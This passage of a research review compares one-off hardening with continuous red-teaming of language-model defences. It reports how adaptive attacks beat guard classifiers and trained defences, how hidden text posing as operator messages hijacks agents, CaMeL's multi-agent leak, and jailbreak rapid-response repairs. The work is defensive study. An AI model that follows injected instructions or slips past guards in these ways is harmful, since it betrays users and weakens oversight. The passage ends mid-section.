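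The trained defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning got past circuit breakers on all the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and past RPO on 98 per cent. It also got past StruQ in every case the researchers tried. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the assigned one with over 80 per cent accuracy, about what an attacker could expect with no defence.

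Keeping MELON secret helped a little. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the search succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks without information about the defence and on 95 per cent with full details of it.

### What people found that programs missed

More than 500 people entered the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an agent to come across in AgentDojo, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was running. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

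Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded on 69 per cent, and at least one person succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people, since it sets a single run of the program against up to several hundred of them. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. The result is still useful to developers because real attackers are also numerous, and once one succeeds, the rest can copy the attack.

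Most of the crowd's attempts failed. For instance, only 0.4 per cent of submissions worked against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini at its low reasoning setting. But if each attempt has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of success, 800 attempts have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

### Why training on known attacks fails

Nasr and colleagues blame the weakness of the trained defences on the attacks used to train them. The available collections are small, so a model can learn the particular examples instead of what makes them attacks. This overfitting does more damage here than in most of machine learning, where future inputs resemble past ones, because an attacker looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. The attacks found by reinforcement learning usually beat these defences by disguising the hidden text as a message from the system's operator.

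Researchers learned this years ago from attacks on image classifiers. An attack program normally follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. This disrupted the standard attack programs, but images that the classifiers would get wrong still existed, and the researchers developed other ways to find them.

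In response to this criticism, later designers tried to attack their own defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past 13 of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked on all of them, and the researchers concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each attack had to be carefully tuned to its defence. That conclusion is now less certain, because language models can do some of the tuning.

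Training image classifiers with Mądry and colleagues' two-level formula, which searches for new attacks in every round, did withstand adaptive attacks. It makes a classifier meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of attack included in the search. Nasr and colleagues recommend the same principle for language models but did not train one to test it. The case for it depends on experiments with many rounds of training.

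A detector trained to withstand attackers who adapt can still fail. Data Sentinel's designers trained its detector with a two-level objective for this purpose, but an attack succeeded by keeping the appearance of the assigned task while redefining its terms. The detector evidently had not learned to notice that change.

### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much time and computing power an attack would take. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and they argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day. But a developer deciding how to divide its effort also cares about how many people would mount such an attack, and a defence that stops casual attackers may prevent a good deal of harm.

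The attackers also had information that customers of a commercial service usually can't see. The search program received the guard classifiers' confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning used against circuit breakers relied on the probabilities that the model assigned to harmful text.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker. A language model rewrites the hidden text over six rounds and learns only how often each version worked. It isn't told which defence is running, and the same text has to work on agents serving different user requests. Against GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, this attacker succeeded in 28 per cent of cases, while the fixed attack never succeeded. With no defence, the same attacker succeeded in 52 per cent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PIGuard, it succeeded in only 4.6 per cent. PIGuard therefore gives real protection against low-resource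 attacks, but it also prevented agents from completing between a quarter and a half of ordinary tasks.

More rounds raised the attacker's success rate only slightly, from 26.0 per cent with two rounds to 30.8 per cent with 12. Giving it PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed reduced its success rate from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent. It began writing text that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. Extra feedback may therefore explain less of Nasr and colleagues' high success rates than one would expect, although a different attack program might have used it better.

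The user's request also mattered. The attacker got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini in 17 per cent of cases when the user named the action and its details, and in 54 per cent when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a file or web page contained. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense, because an agent that is looking for instructions will have trouble rejecting the attacker's.

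The 2026 evidence on jailbreaks is thinner. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers with full knowledge of existing jailbreak detectors can reduce the detectors' success rate to nearly zero. Its authors propose their own detector, so they had an interest in showing that the others fail, but the result agrees with Nasr and colleagues' findings.

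Nasr and colleagues' study tested only fixed defences, which is its biggest gap for choosing between hardening and continuous repair. Nobody retrained a classifier after the first successful attack or closed an account after 50 suspicious failures. Stopping an attacker after 50 independent attempts, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of success, would cut the chance of at least one success from 96 to 18 per cent. The actual benefit would be smaller, because attackers can open more accounts and someone planning a prompt injection can practise on their own agent.

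The study is good evidence that a defence can pass a fixed test yet offer little protection. It doesn't show that updating works, because the attacker can start a new search after every update. A developer can search for attacks too, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, but this helps only if attackers take longer to get around the repairs than the developer takes to make them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

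A system can be safe without recognising attacks at all, which is a good argument for one-off hardening. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a program can detect a particular password much more easily than dangerous advice, so this method wouldn't stop most jailbreaks.

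Some developers limit which capabilities an agent can combine. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent shouldn't do all three of these in one session without supervision: read untrusted text, reach private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that can read a malicious email but can't send anything has no way to forward the user's inbox to a stranger.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It tries to keep all three abilities and control how information moves between them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

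CaMeL gives a planning model the request but not the notes. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, then runs the program line by line. When a line requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to a second language model that has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.

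Hidden text that tells the agent to delete every file has no effect on the plan because the planner can't read it. The model that can read it can't delete anything. But the attacker can still trick the reading model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the two models had this flaw.

The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from untrusted text inherits that text's tags. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. The policy might allow emails to known contacts but require the user's approval for any address that came from a document. The interpreter would then need the user's approval before sending the document to the attacker's address.

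*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that trusted information alone determines the plan. The planner writes a program from the user's request, and the agent acts by running that program on the text it reads. An attacker who controls the text can influence which branch of the program the agent takes, for example by changing a hotel's rating when the user has asked to book any hotel rated above four. The attacker can't add an action that the program doesn't already contain.

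Unlike a success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks somebody tried. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because it meant their attacks were bound to fail on most of the tasks they had selected. Five of those 14 researchers also helped write the CaMeL paper, so an independent test would be welcome. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and rated it the most effective of ten defences overall.

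### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's planner must decide how to process a document or search result without seeing it, so it makes mistakes that an ordinary agent would notice and correct. Some requests are impossible to plan at all. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't write the steps without reading the list.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested it on professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so models that plan better may make the design more practical.

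Other tests found larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL let no attacks through but also completed no tasks. They chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves because that would have required writing extensive policies for each setting.

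CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies, and that people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. A policy that checks one action at a time can also miss problems that involve a whole sequence of actions. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express this, so the researchers add a program that checks the entire plan before it runs. A company that adopts CaMeL will probably spend less time chasing new wordings of attacks, but it will need people to keep the rules up to date as its tools and staff change.

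The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text hidden in the applicant database passed safely through two of the agents as data. The coordinating agent then included that text in its instructions to the third, which treated them as a trusted request and emailed the summary to an outsider as well as the colleague.

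They prove that this is a general problem. If an agent can read untrusted text and then give another agent instructions that depend on it, the second agent's plan also depends on untrusted text, whatever protection each agent has individually. Their solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter keep untrusted values out of the instructions.

In tests on five models, fixed attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases with no CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with separate channels. The separate channels lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Because the attacks were fixed, these results don't show how the system would fare against an attacker who adapts, so confidence in the repair has to come mainly from the proof. Still, the designers had to repair the structure only once for this whole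 class of attack, which is much better than retraining a classifier each time an attack is disguised in a new way.

### Why this doesn't stop jailbreaks

CaMeL protects a user from attacks in other people's text. It assumes the user is honest, and Nikolaou and colleagues list the user's prompt among its trusted inputs. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the disguised request goes directly to the planner.

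The harm in a jailbreak may also lie entirely in the answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, so there is often no action for a policy to block. CaMeL's tags record where information came from, not whether it is dangerous. Policies could help a little when a user needs the agent's tools to do damage, for instance by preventing the agent from connecting to computers outside the user's company, but someone has to decide in advance what each user may do.

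For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to CaMeL is to withhold dangerous abilities from most users, as OpenAI does in part by giving customers different levels of access. A jailbreak can't unlock a tool that the user's account doesn't have, but it can still draw out anything the model knows. Developers who want to offer a knowledgeable model to the public must therefore still rely on trained refusals and classifiers, the kinds of defence that adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten.

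## Experiments that compare one round of adversarial training with many

A model that has learned to resist known attacks often fails against new ones, so developers can attack it again, train it on the attacks that worked, and repeat the process. Researchers have tried this with reading tests, the board game Go and, more recently, chatbots. Repetition usually helped, although a Go program that had been through nine rounds could still lose most of its games to a newly trained attacker.

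### Twenty rounds of human-written examples

The experiment with the most rounds is now mostly of historical interest, because it used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that sorts text into categories and can't hold a conversation. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked the model to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. For example, if the paragraph says that Ann has two brothers, it follows that she isn't an only child, but not that she is the youngest.

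Paid crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs from old books. One group wrote without seeing a model. A second group saw a fixed model's answers and earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it, provided other workers agreed on the right answer. A third group had the same task and bonus, but the researchers retrained its model after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds, at about one round a day.

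For the test, the researchers and five specialists wrote 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model, and dropped 21 that people found unclear. In the first four rounds, the statements written without a model produced the most accurate classifier. After 20 rounds, the most accurate classifier was the one trained on statements written against the updated model. It got 84.4 per cent right and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on statements written without a model, which implies that the latter got about 79 per cent right. The classifier trained on statements written against the fixed model came in between. All the differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2 per cent, so a large gap remained even after 20 rounds on only ten paragraphs.

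Updating the model probably helped because it made the workers vary their methods. Their success rate stayed about the same against the fixed model, so they had little reason to change. It fell against the updated model, and they wrote longer, more varied statements. Each of these cost about twice as much as a statement written without a model. However, accuracy from the cheaper statements had levelled off, so buying twice as many would probably not have closed the gap.

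The statements also remained useful for a different model. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer classifier, on the same three collections, it scored 83.1 per cent with statements written without a model, 84.6 per cent with those written against the fixed model, and 85.8 per cent with those written against the updated one. Updating the target therefore added a modest 1.2 percentage points. On two outside test sets with different paragraphs, none of the collections gave a clear advantage, so many rounds had improved coverage of these ten paragraphs but not the model's reading in general.

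### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Wallace and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary statements, which is weak evidence about security. A 2024 experiment, also historical by now, tested repeated training in the board game Go, against opponents that were trying to win. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned to beat several Go programs this way without a computer's help.

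*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this "cyclic attack". The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second was nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games or used up its computing budget. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether KataGo's architecture caused the weakness.

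They then trained new attackers against each defended system. In the table, search is the number of search steps the defender takes before each move, and 64 steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. Compute is the total computation used to train the attacker, as a share of that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Attacker | Compute | Defender's search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
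| Original KataGo | Original cyclic attack | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | Original cyclic attack | 10% | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
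| Nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| New architecture | Retrained cyclic attack | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is a small example of continuous repair. Its developer began adding attack positions to its training in December 2022, and a retrained attacker won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 version with two more attacks. The developer added positions from both in February 2024, and another cyclic attack then beat the May 2024 version. The attackers differed in how much training they had, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting weaker. But after more than a year of repairs, it was still vulnerable to this type of attack.

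The nine-round defender did better in some respects. It nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, and a fresh attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But at lower search, the nine rounds seem to have helped very little. The fresh attacker won more than 60 per cent of games at 256 steps after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original attacker learned to exploit the original KataGo. The defender also became somewhat worse at ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 steps.

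### Why the retrained Go program still lost

The nine rounds didn't produce enough variety. Each attacker started from the previous one, and all used versions of the cyclic attack that differed in the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. A human who understands one version can easily defend against the others, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. The defender learned to beat each version without learning what they had in common, so another variant could still beat it.

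More rounds might have helped, but finding attacks took a lot of computing. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to train attackers as to train the defender to beat them. They suggest that more efficient ways of finding attacks would allow training on a much larger and more varied collection. Even then, the collection might need to include other kinds of attack. Training on cyclic attacks might not prevent the non-cyclic attack in the table, which leads KataGo to give away two stones that it then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a board position.

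The new architecture was no safer, so the usual type of neural network is not the cause of the weakness. However, the researchers had trained this defender only briefly, so its attacker used more than four times as much compute as the defender did. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much compute someone would need to attack a well-trained program of this type. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from training a program mainly against itself, since an opponent with the same weaknesses rarely exposes them.

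This experiment had nine rounds, but its final test was closer to one-off hardening than to continuous red-teaming, because the researchers stopped updating the defender and gave new attackers hundreds of GPU-days to study it. A defender that kept learning from its losses might have been harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while attackers are still searching as a possible next step.

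### A language model that attacks itself

Recent experiments with language models have replaced separate rounds with faster loops. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, so both sides change at every training step. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats the following loop:

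1. The program draws a batch of plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It sends half of each kind directly to the defender and the rest to the attacker.
2. The model, playing the attacker, reasons privately and rewrites its request. It should make a harmful request look innocent without losing the harmful aim, or make a harmless request look suspicious.
3. The same model, playing the defender, sees only the rewritten request. It also reasons privately before it answers.
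4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
5. The program calculates rewards for both roles and updates the one set of weights that they share. The next batch therefore has a slightly different attacker and defender.

With the tutoring assistant that isn't allowed to write essays, the attacker might disguise a request for a finished essay or make a question about essay structure look like cheating. The attacker wins if the defender writes the essay or refuses to help with the question.

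The reward has two main parts, one for the harmfulness of the answer and one for refusing at the right time. If each is worth one point, the main outcomes score as follows.

| Request | Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Responds without giving harmful help | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +2 | −2 |
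| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Both roles get a smaller reward for keeping to the required format. The attacker also gets a smaller reward for preserving the original request's aim, since it could otherwise turn every request into something else. With equal weights, the defender scores two points below the best outcome for a false refusal and four points below it for harmful help.

Liu and colleagues support their method with a result from game theory. They treat training as the problem

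$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\text{average}\,\bigl[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>D</sub> are the strategies of the attacker and defender, *y<sub>A</sub>* is the request, *y<sub>D</sub>* is the response, and *r* is the judge's score. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. At equilibrium, every response is safe. If some request drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. The defender could then raise its average to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

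The proof does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only what the judge accepts. The Go experiment is a reason for caution, because KataGo also trained against itself for years, and that training did not reveal a weakness that a much smaller program could exploit.

### How much self-play added

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with "defender-only" training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of requests. In the versions below, both methods also included training on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities. Success rates are shares of test requests. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of disguised harmful requests, and the last two columns use disguised harmless ones. The final row is for a version of Llama with most of its safety training removed.

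| Model | WildJailbreak successes: original | Fixed | Self-play | HarmBench successes: fixed | Self-play | False refusals: fixed | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
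| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% | 10.6% | 19.4% |

Self-play clearly beat fixed training on WildJailbreak. On HarmBench, the advantage was small for three models and slightly negative for the other two. One likely reason for the difference between the benchmarks is that the training requests also came from WildJailbreak, although the researchers trained on its plain requests and tested on its disguised ones. Self-play also caused more false refusals in every model, with a small increase in four and a large one in the fifth.

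The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of facing an attacker that kept changing from the benefit of practicing against disguised requests. The self-play models had both, while the defender-only models appear to have trained on plain requests. The comparison had no third version trained on a fixed set of disguised requests generated once by the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a single round would have achieved.

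Other measurements suggest that the changing opponent did affect the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. Wallace and colleagues' crowdworkers also produced more varied examples when their target changed. The Go attackers kept returning to rings even though their target changed too, so a changing target encourages variety but does not ensure it.

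Liu and colleagues also ran three automated attack programs that weren't used in training. For the 14B Qwen model, the success rate after self-play fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent for a program that repeatedly refines a single message, and from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent for one that evolves messages by mutation and selection. The third program spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Its success rate on 50 harmful requests fell from 76 to 66 per cent, a difference of five requests that could easily be chance. The training attacker sent only single messages, so weak protection against longer conversations isn't surprising. The researchers didn't report these tests for the defender-only models, which would have been the most important comparison here.

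Self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer than defender-only training, but about the same time when both included ordinary conversations. A run took only two to four hours on four GPUs. The models were small by current standards, and a frontier model would need far more compute.

### Rewriting the filter each round

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and revised its guardrail, a set of rules that screens the conversation. A "red team" agent tries to get harmful answers past the guardrail, and a "blue team" agent studies the successful attacks and writes new rules. The program then checks the new rules on harmless requests before the next round.

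The guardrail blocked none of the red team's attacks at the start and 45 per cent after four rounds. Over the same rounds, the average number of turns needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.09. False refusals stayed low, and later guardrails blocked old attacks at least as well as earlier guardrails had.

The researchers also tested the first and last guardrails on 100 prompts from four public collections. On one collection, the share of attacks blocked rose only from 96 to 99 per cent. The first guardrail therefore looked almost perfect on published attacks, although it was useless against an attacker working on it directly. A test that used only published attacks would have missed most of the improvement from the four rounds.

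In a second experiment, a pair of adversarial agents, a red team and a blue team, repaired ten known flaws in a web program for pharmacies. After five rounds, 90 per cent of the repairs worked and none had broken the service. A comparison system of cooperating agents often stopped attacks by breaking the program, and its rate of service disruption reached 60 per cent. The red team's detailed reports apparently helped the blue team make narrower repairs. But the comparison system also worked over several rounds, so the experiment compared adversarial with cooperative agents, not many rounds with one.

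### Adding new attacks without forgetting old ones

Training a model to resist a new attack may make it worse at resisting earlier ones. Dai and Xiang (2024), in *Position*, argued that designers should make a defence strong at the start and also provide a way to adapt it quickly. They named one version of this goal *continual adaptive robustness*, in which the defender learns about new kinds of attack over time and updates the model to resist them.

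Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, state the goal formally. Let *K(t)* be the set of attacks that the defender knows about at time *t*, and let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the model in use. The loss *L(h<sub>t</sub>, t)* is the model's average error when each input meets whichever attack in *K(t)* does the most damage. The defence must satisfy

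$$L(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if any attack became known less than }\Delta t\text{ ago}\\[2pt] \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with δ<sub>known</sub> smaller than δ<sub>unknown</sub>. Suppose a developer tolerates a 10 per cent error normally and 30 per cent for five days after learning of a new attack. If a new attack turns up every 20 days, the looser limit applies a quarter of the time. If one turns up every four days, it applies all the time, and the developer never has to meet the stricter one. The definition is therefore only demanding when Δ*t* is short compared with the gap between attacks.

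The definition also measures time only from when the defender discovers an attack, so a developer could meet it and still leave users exposed for months to an attack it hadn't noticed.

One-off hardening can meet the definition only if the limits are high, because a defence that never changes has to resist every future attack from the start. Retraining from scratch after each discovery can give better protection but makes Δ*t* long. As a compromise, Dai and colleagues trained an image classifier fully against one kind of attack, then fine-tuned it briefly whenever they introduced another. In their main experiments, the initial training made 100 passes through the data and each update made ten.

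Fine-tuning only on the newest attack weakened the classifier against earlier ones. To reduce this, Dai and colleagues used a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks:

$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le M\cdot\text{average}\Bigl[\max_{x'\text{ in }C_1}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert+\max_{x'\text{ in }C_2}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert\Bigr]+D$$

*C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the altered versions of image *x* that each attack can make, and *h(x)* is the list of scores the classifier gives to the possible answers. *M* measures how quickly the loss can change with those scores, and *D* is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. If neither attack can change the scores much, protection against one should mostly carry over to the other. The researchers therefore added a penalty for large score changes to the training objective. The penalty directly limits these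 changes only for the attack used in training, so it can't guarantee much about an unseen attack.

The experiments tested sequences of four attacks on three sets of images. The attacks included small pixel changes, spatial distortions and shifts in colour. The main measure was the share of images that the classifier got right under every attack considered. Adding the penalty to training improved this share by 5.48 per cent across those three kinds of attack. In separate tests of the fine-tuning stage, the improvement reached 7.85 per cent. These are useful gains for little extra computation, but they come from image classifiers facing attacks with precise mathematical limits, which rewordings of a request don't have.

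The other experiments mostly avoided forgetting more simply, by keeping the old material. Wallace and colleagues retrained on every statement collected so far, and the Go defender's practice data included games from all earlier rounds. The RvB guardrail adds new rules to its existing ones. For a language model, this means storing old attacks and including some in each update, which takes more computation as the collection grows.

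### Whether extra computing favours attack or defence

Many rounds of adversarial training take more computing than one, so their value depends on how much more computing they force an attacker to use. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides use more computing. They warn that experiments with a single fixed compute budget reveal little about this balance, because a larger budget for either side could change the attack success rate drastically.

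*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing they use, cites Howe and colleagues' findings that more computing makes attacks substantially and predictably more effective, and that larger models aren't consistently harder to attack. In its own tests on Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the benefit of size also depended on the kind of attack. Developers therefore can't count on a larger model being safer without work specifically on defence.

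Suppose the computing an attacker needs, *A*, grows with the computing used for defence, *D*, as *A* ∝ *D*<sup>β</sup>. If β is 1, doubling *D* also doubles *A*. If β is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple *D* to double *A*, and quadruple it again for each further doubling.

The Go results are mixed. The original KataGo took about 21,700 GPU-days to train. The nine-round version took about 28,300, or 31 per cent more, including the compute used to train the attackers it learned from. At 4,096 search steps, an attacker trained for about 2,200 GPU-days won 97 per cent of games against the original, while one trained for about 7,300, more than three times as much, won 59 per cent against the nine-round version. The extra defence looks worthwhile at this level of search. At 512 steps, however, a fresh attacker needed only 1,401 GPU-days to win 81 per cent of games.

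But each of these figures is only an upper limit on the effort an attack needs, because somebody with a better method might need far less. A developer can measure the effort it put into defence, but it can never be sure that it has found the attack that takes the least effort. The defender also has to do its own training, while attackers can share a finished method.

Extra computation at the time of use can also help. In Go, more search almost completely defeated the fresh attacker, but the original KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games to the original attack when it searched ten million steps a move. Howe and colleagues also cite evidence that letting a language model compute for longer before it answers can make it more robust. This could be worthwhile against attacks that a model can recognise with more computation, although it makes every answer slower and more expensive.

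### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments used real attackers. Wallace and colleagues paid people to fool a classifier about old books, and the others mainly used programs. A program follows the method its designers gave it, whereas people on the internet copy each other's tricks, combine them and give up when the effort isn't worth it. Experiments with simulated attackers may therefore overstate the danger from persistent search and understate the danger from new ideas.

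The experiments also don't fully match the budgets of the methods they compare. Wallace and colleagues collected the same number of statements from each group, but those written to fool a model cost about twice as much. Liu and colleagues matched the training time of their two main versions but didn't include a version trained on one round of attacks. Tseng and colleagues didn't test a single round with as much computing as they used for nine. A repeated method that gets more resources or better data may do better for that reason alone.

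The choice of test attackers can also bias the result. The RvB guardrail's 45 per cent comes from tests against the same kind of red team that helped to build it, which probably overstates the benefit of repetition. The Go experiment used new attackers but stopped updating the defender, so it probably understates the benefit of continuing repairs.

A fairer experiment would give two teams the same model, staff and computing budget. One team would spend everything before release, while the other would keep half for updates over the next six months. Attackers who had no part in either team's training would try to break both systems throughout that time. The researchers would count the days on which a working attack was available, the false refusals and the harmful tasks the attackers completed. They would also need to repeat the comparison with different budgets, since Wallace and colleagues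 would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had stopped after four rounds.

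## Experiments on repairing a defence after a new attack appears

A team that saves part of its budget for updates needs a way to repair its defence before many people use a new attack. At first, the team may have only one example of the attack to learn from. Peng and colleagues tested whether one example is enough. Other researchers have since tried similar repairs on dated records of attacks and in a commercial product.

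### Repairing a guard from one example

Rapid response, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, has four steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that worked, for instance by reviewing stored conversations.
2. A language model summarises the trick behind the jailbreak, then writes many variants that use the same trick to ask for other forbidden things.
3. The developer retrains the guard classifier on these variants, together with ordinary harmless questions.
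4. The developer puts the new guard in front of the main model, whose own weights stay the same.

To test this, the researchers chose six jailbreak strategies. In one, the attacker writes the request in a cipher. In another, the attacker works up to the request over several turns of conversation. In a third, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The researchers ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to get examples for the repair and on another 100 to test the repair. They also ran an altered version of each strategy on a further 100 requests. The altered version of the cipher strategy, for example, uses a different cipher.

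They protected three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta that reads the user's input. For each strategy they had another model make 1,000 attempts at writing a variant. They then compared five ways to use the variants:

- fine-tuning the guard on them
- having a language model write text-matching rules that block them
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts
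- showing the guard the five most similar known attacks each time it reads a new input
- adding protective text to the end of the user's message.

After one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning the guard worked best. It cut the share of test attacks that succeeded more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. The text-matching rules cut that share more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect than fine-tuning did on the altered versions.

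The difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold cut in the success rate matters when attackers can retry. Suppose a jailbreak worked on 48 per cent of attempts before the repair. A 240-fold cut would leave 0.2 per cent, and a 15-fold cut would leave 3.2 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once with the original strategy and about an 80 per cent chance with an altered one.

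### Why a thousand variants helped

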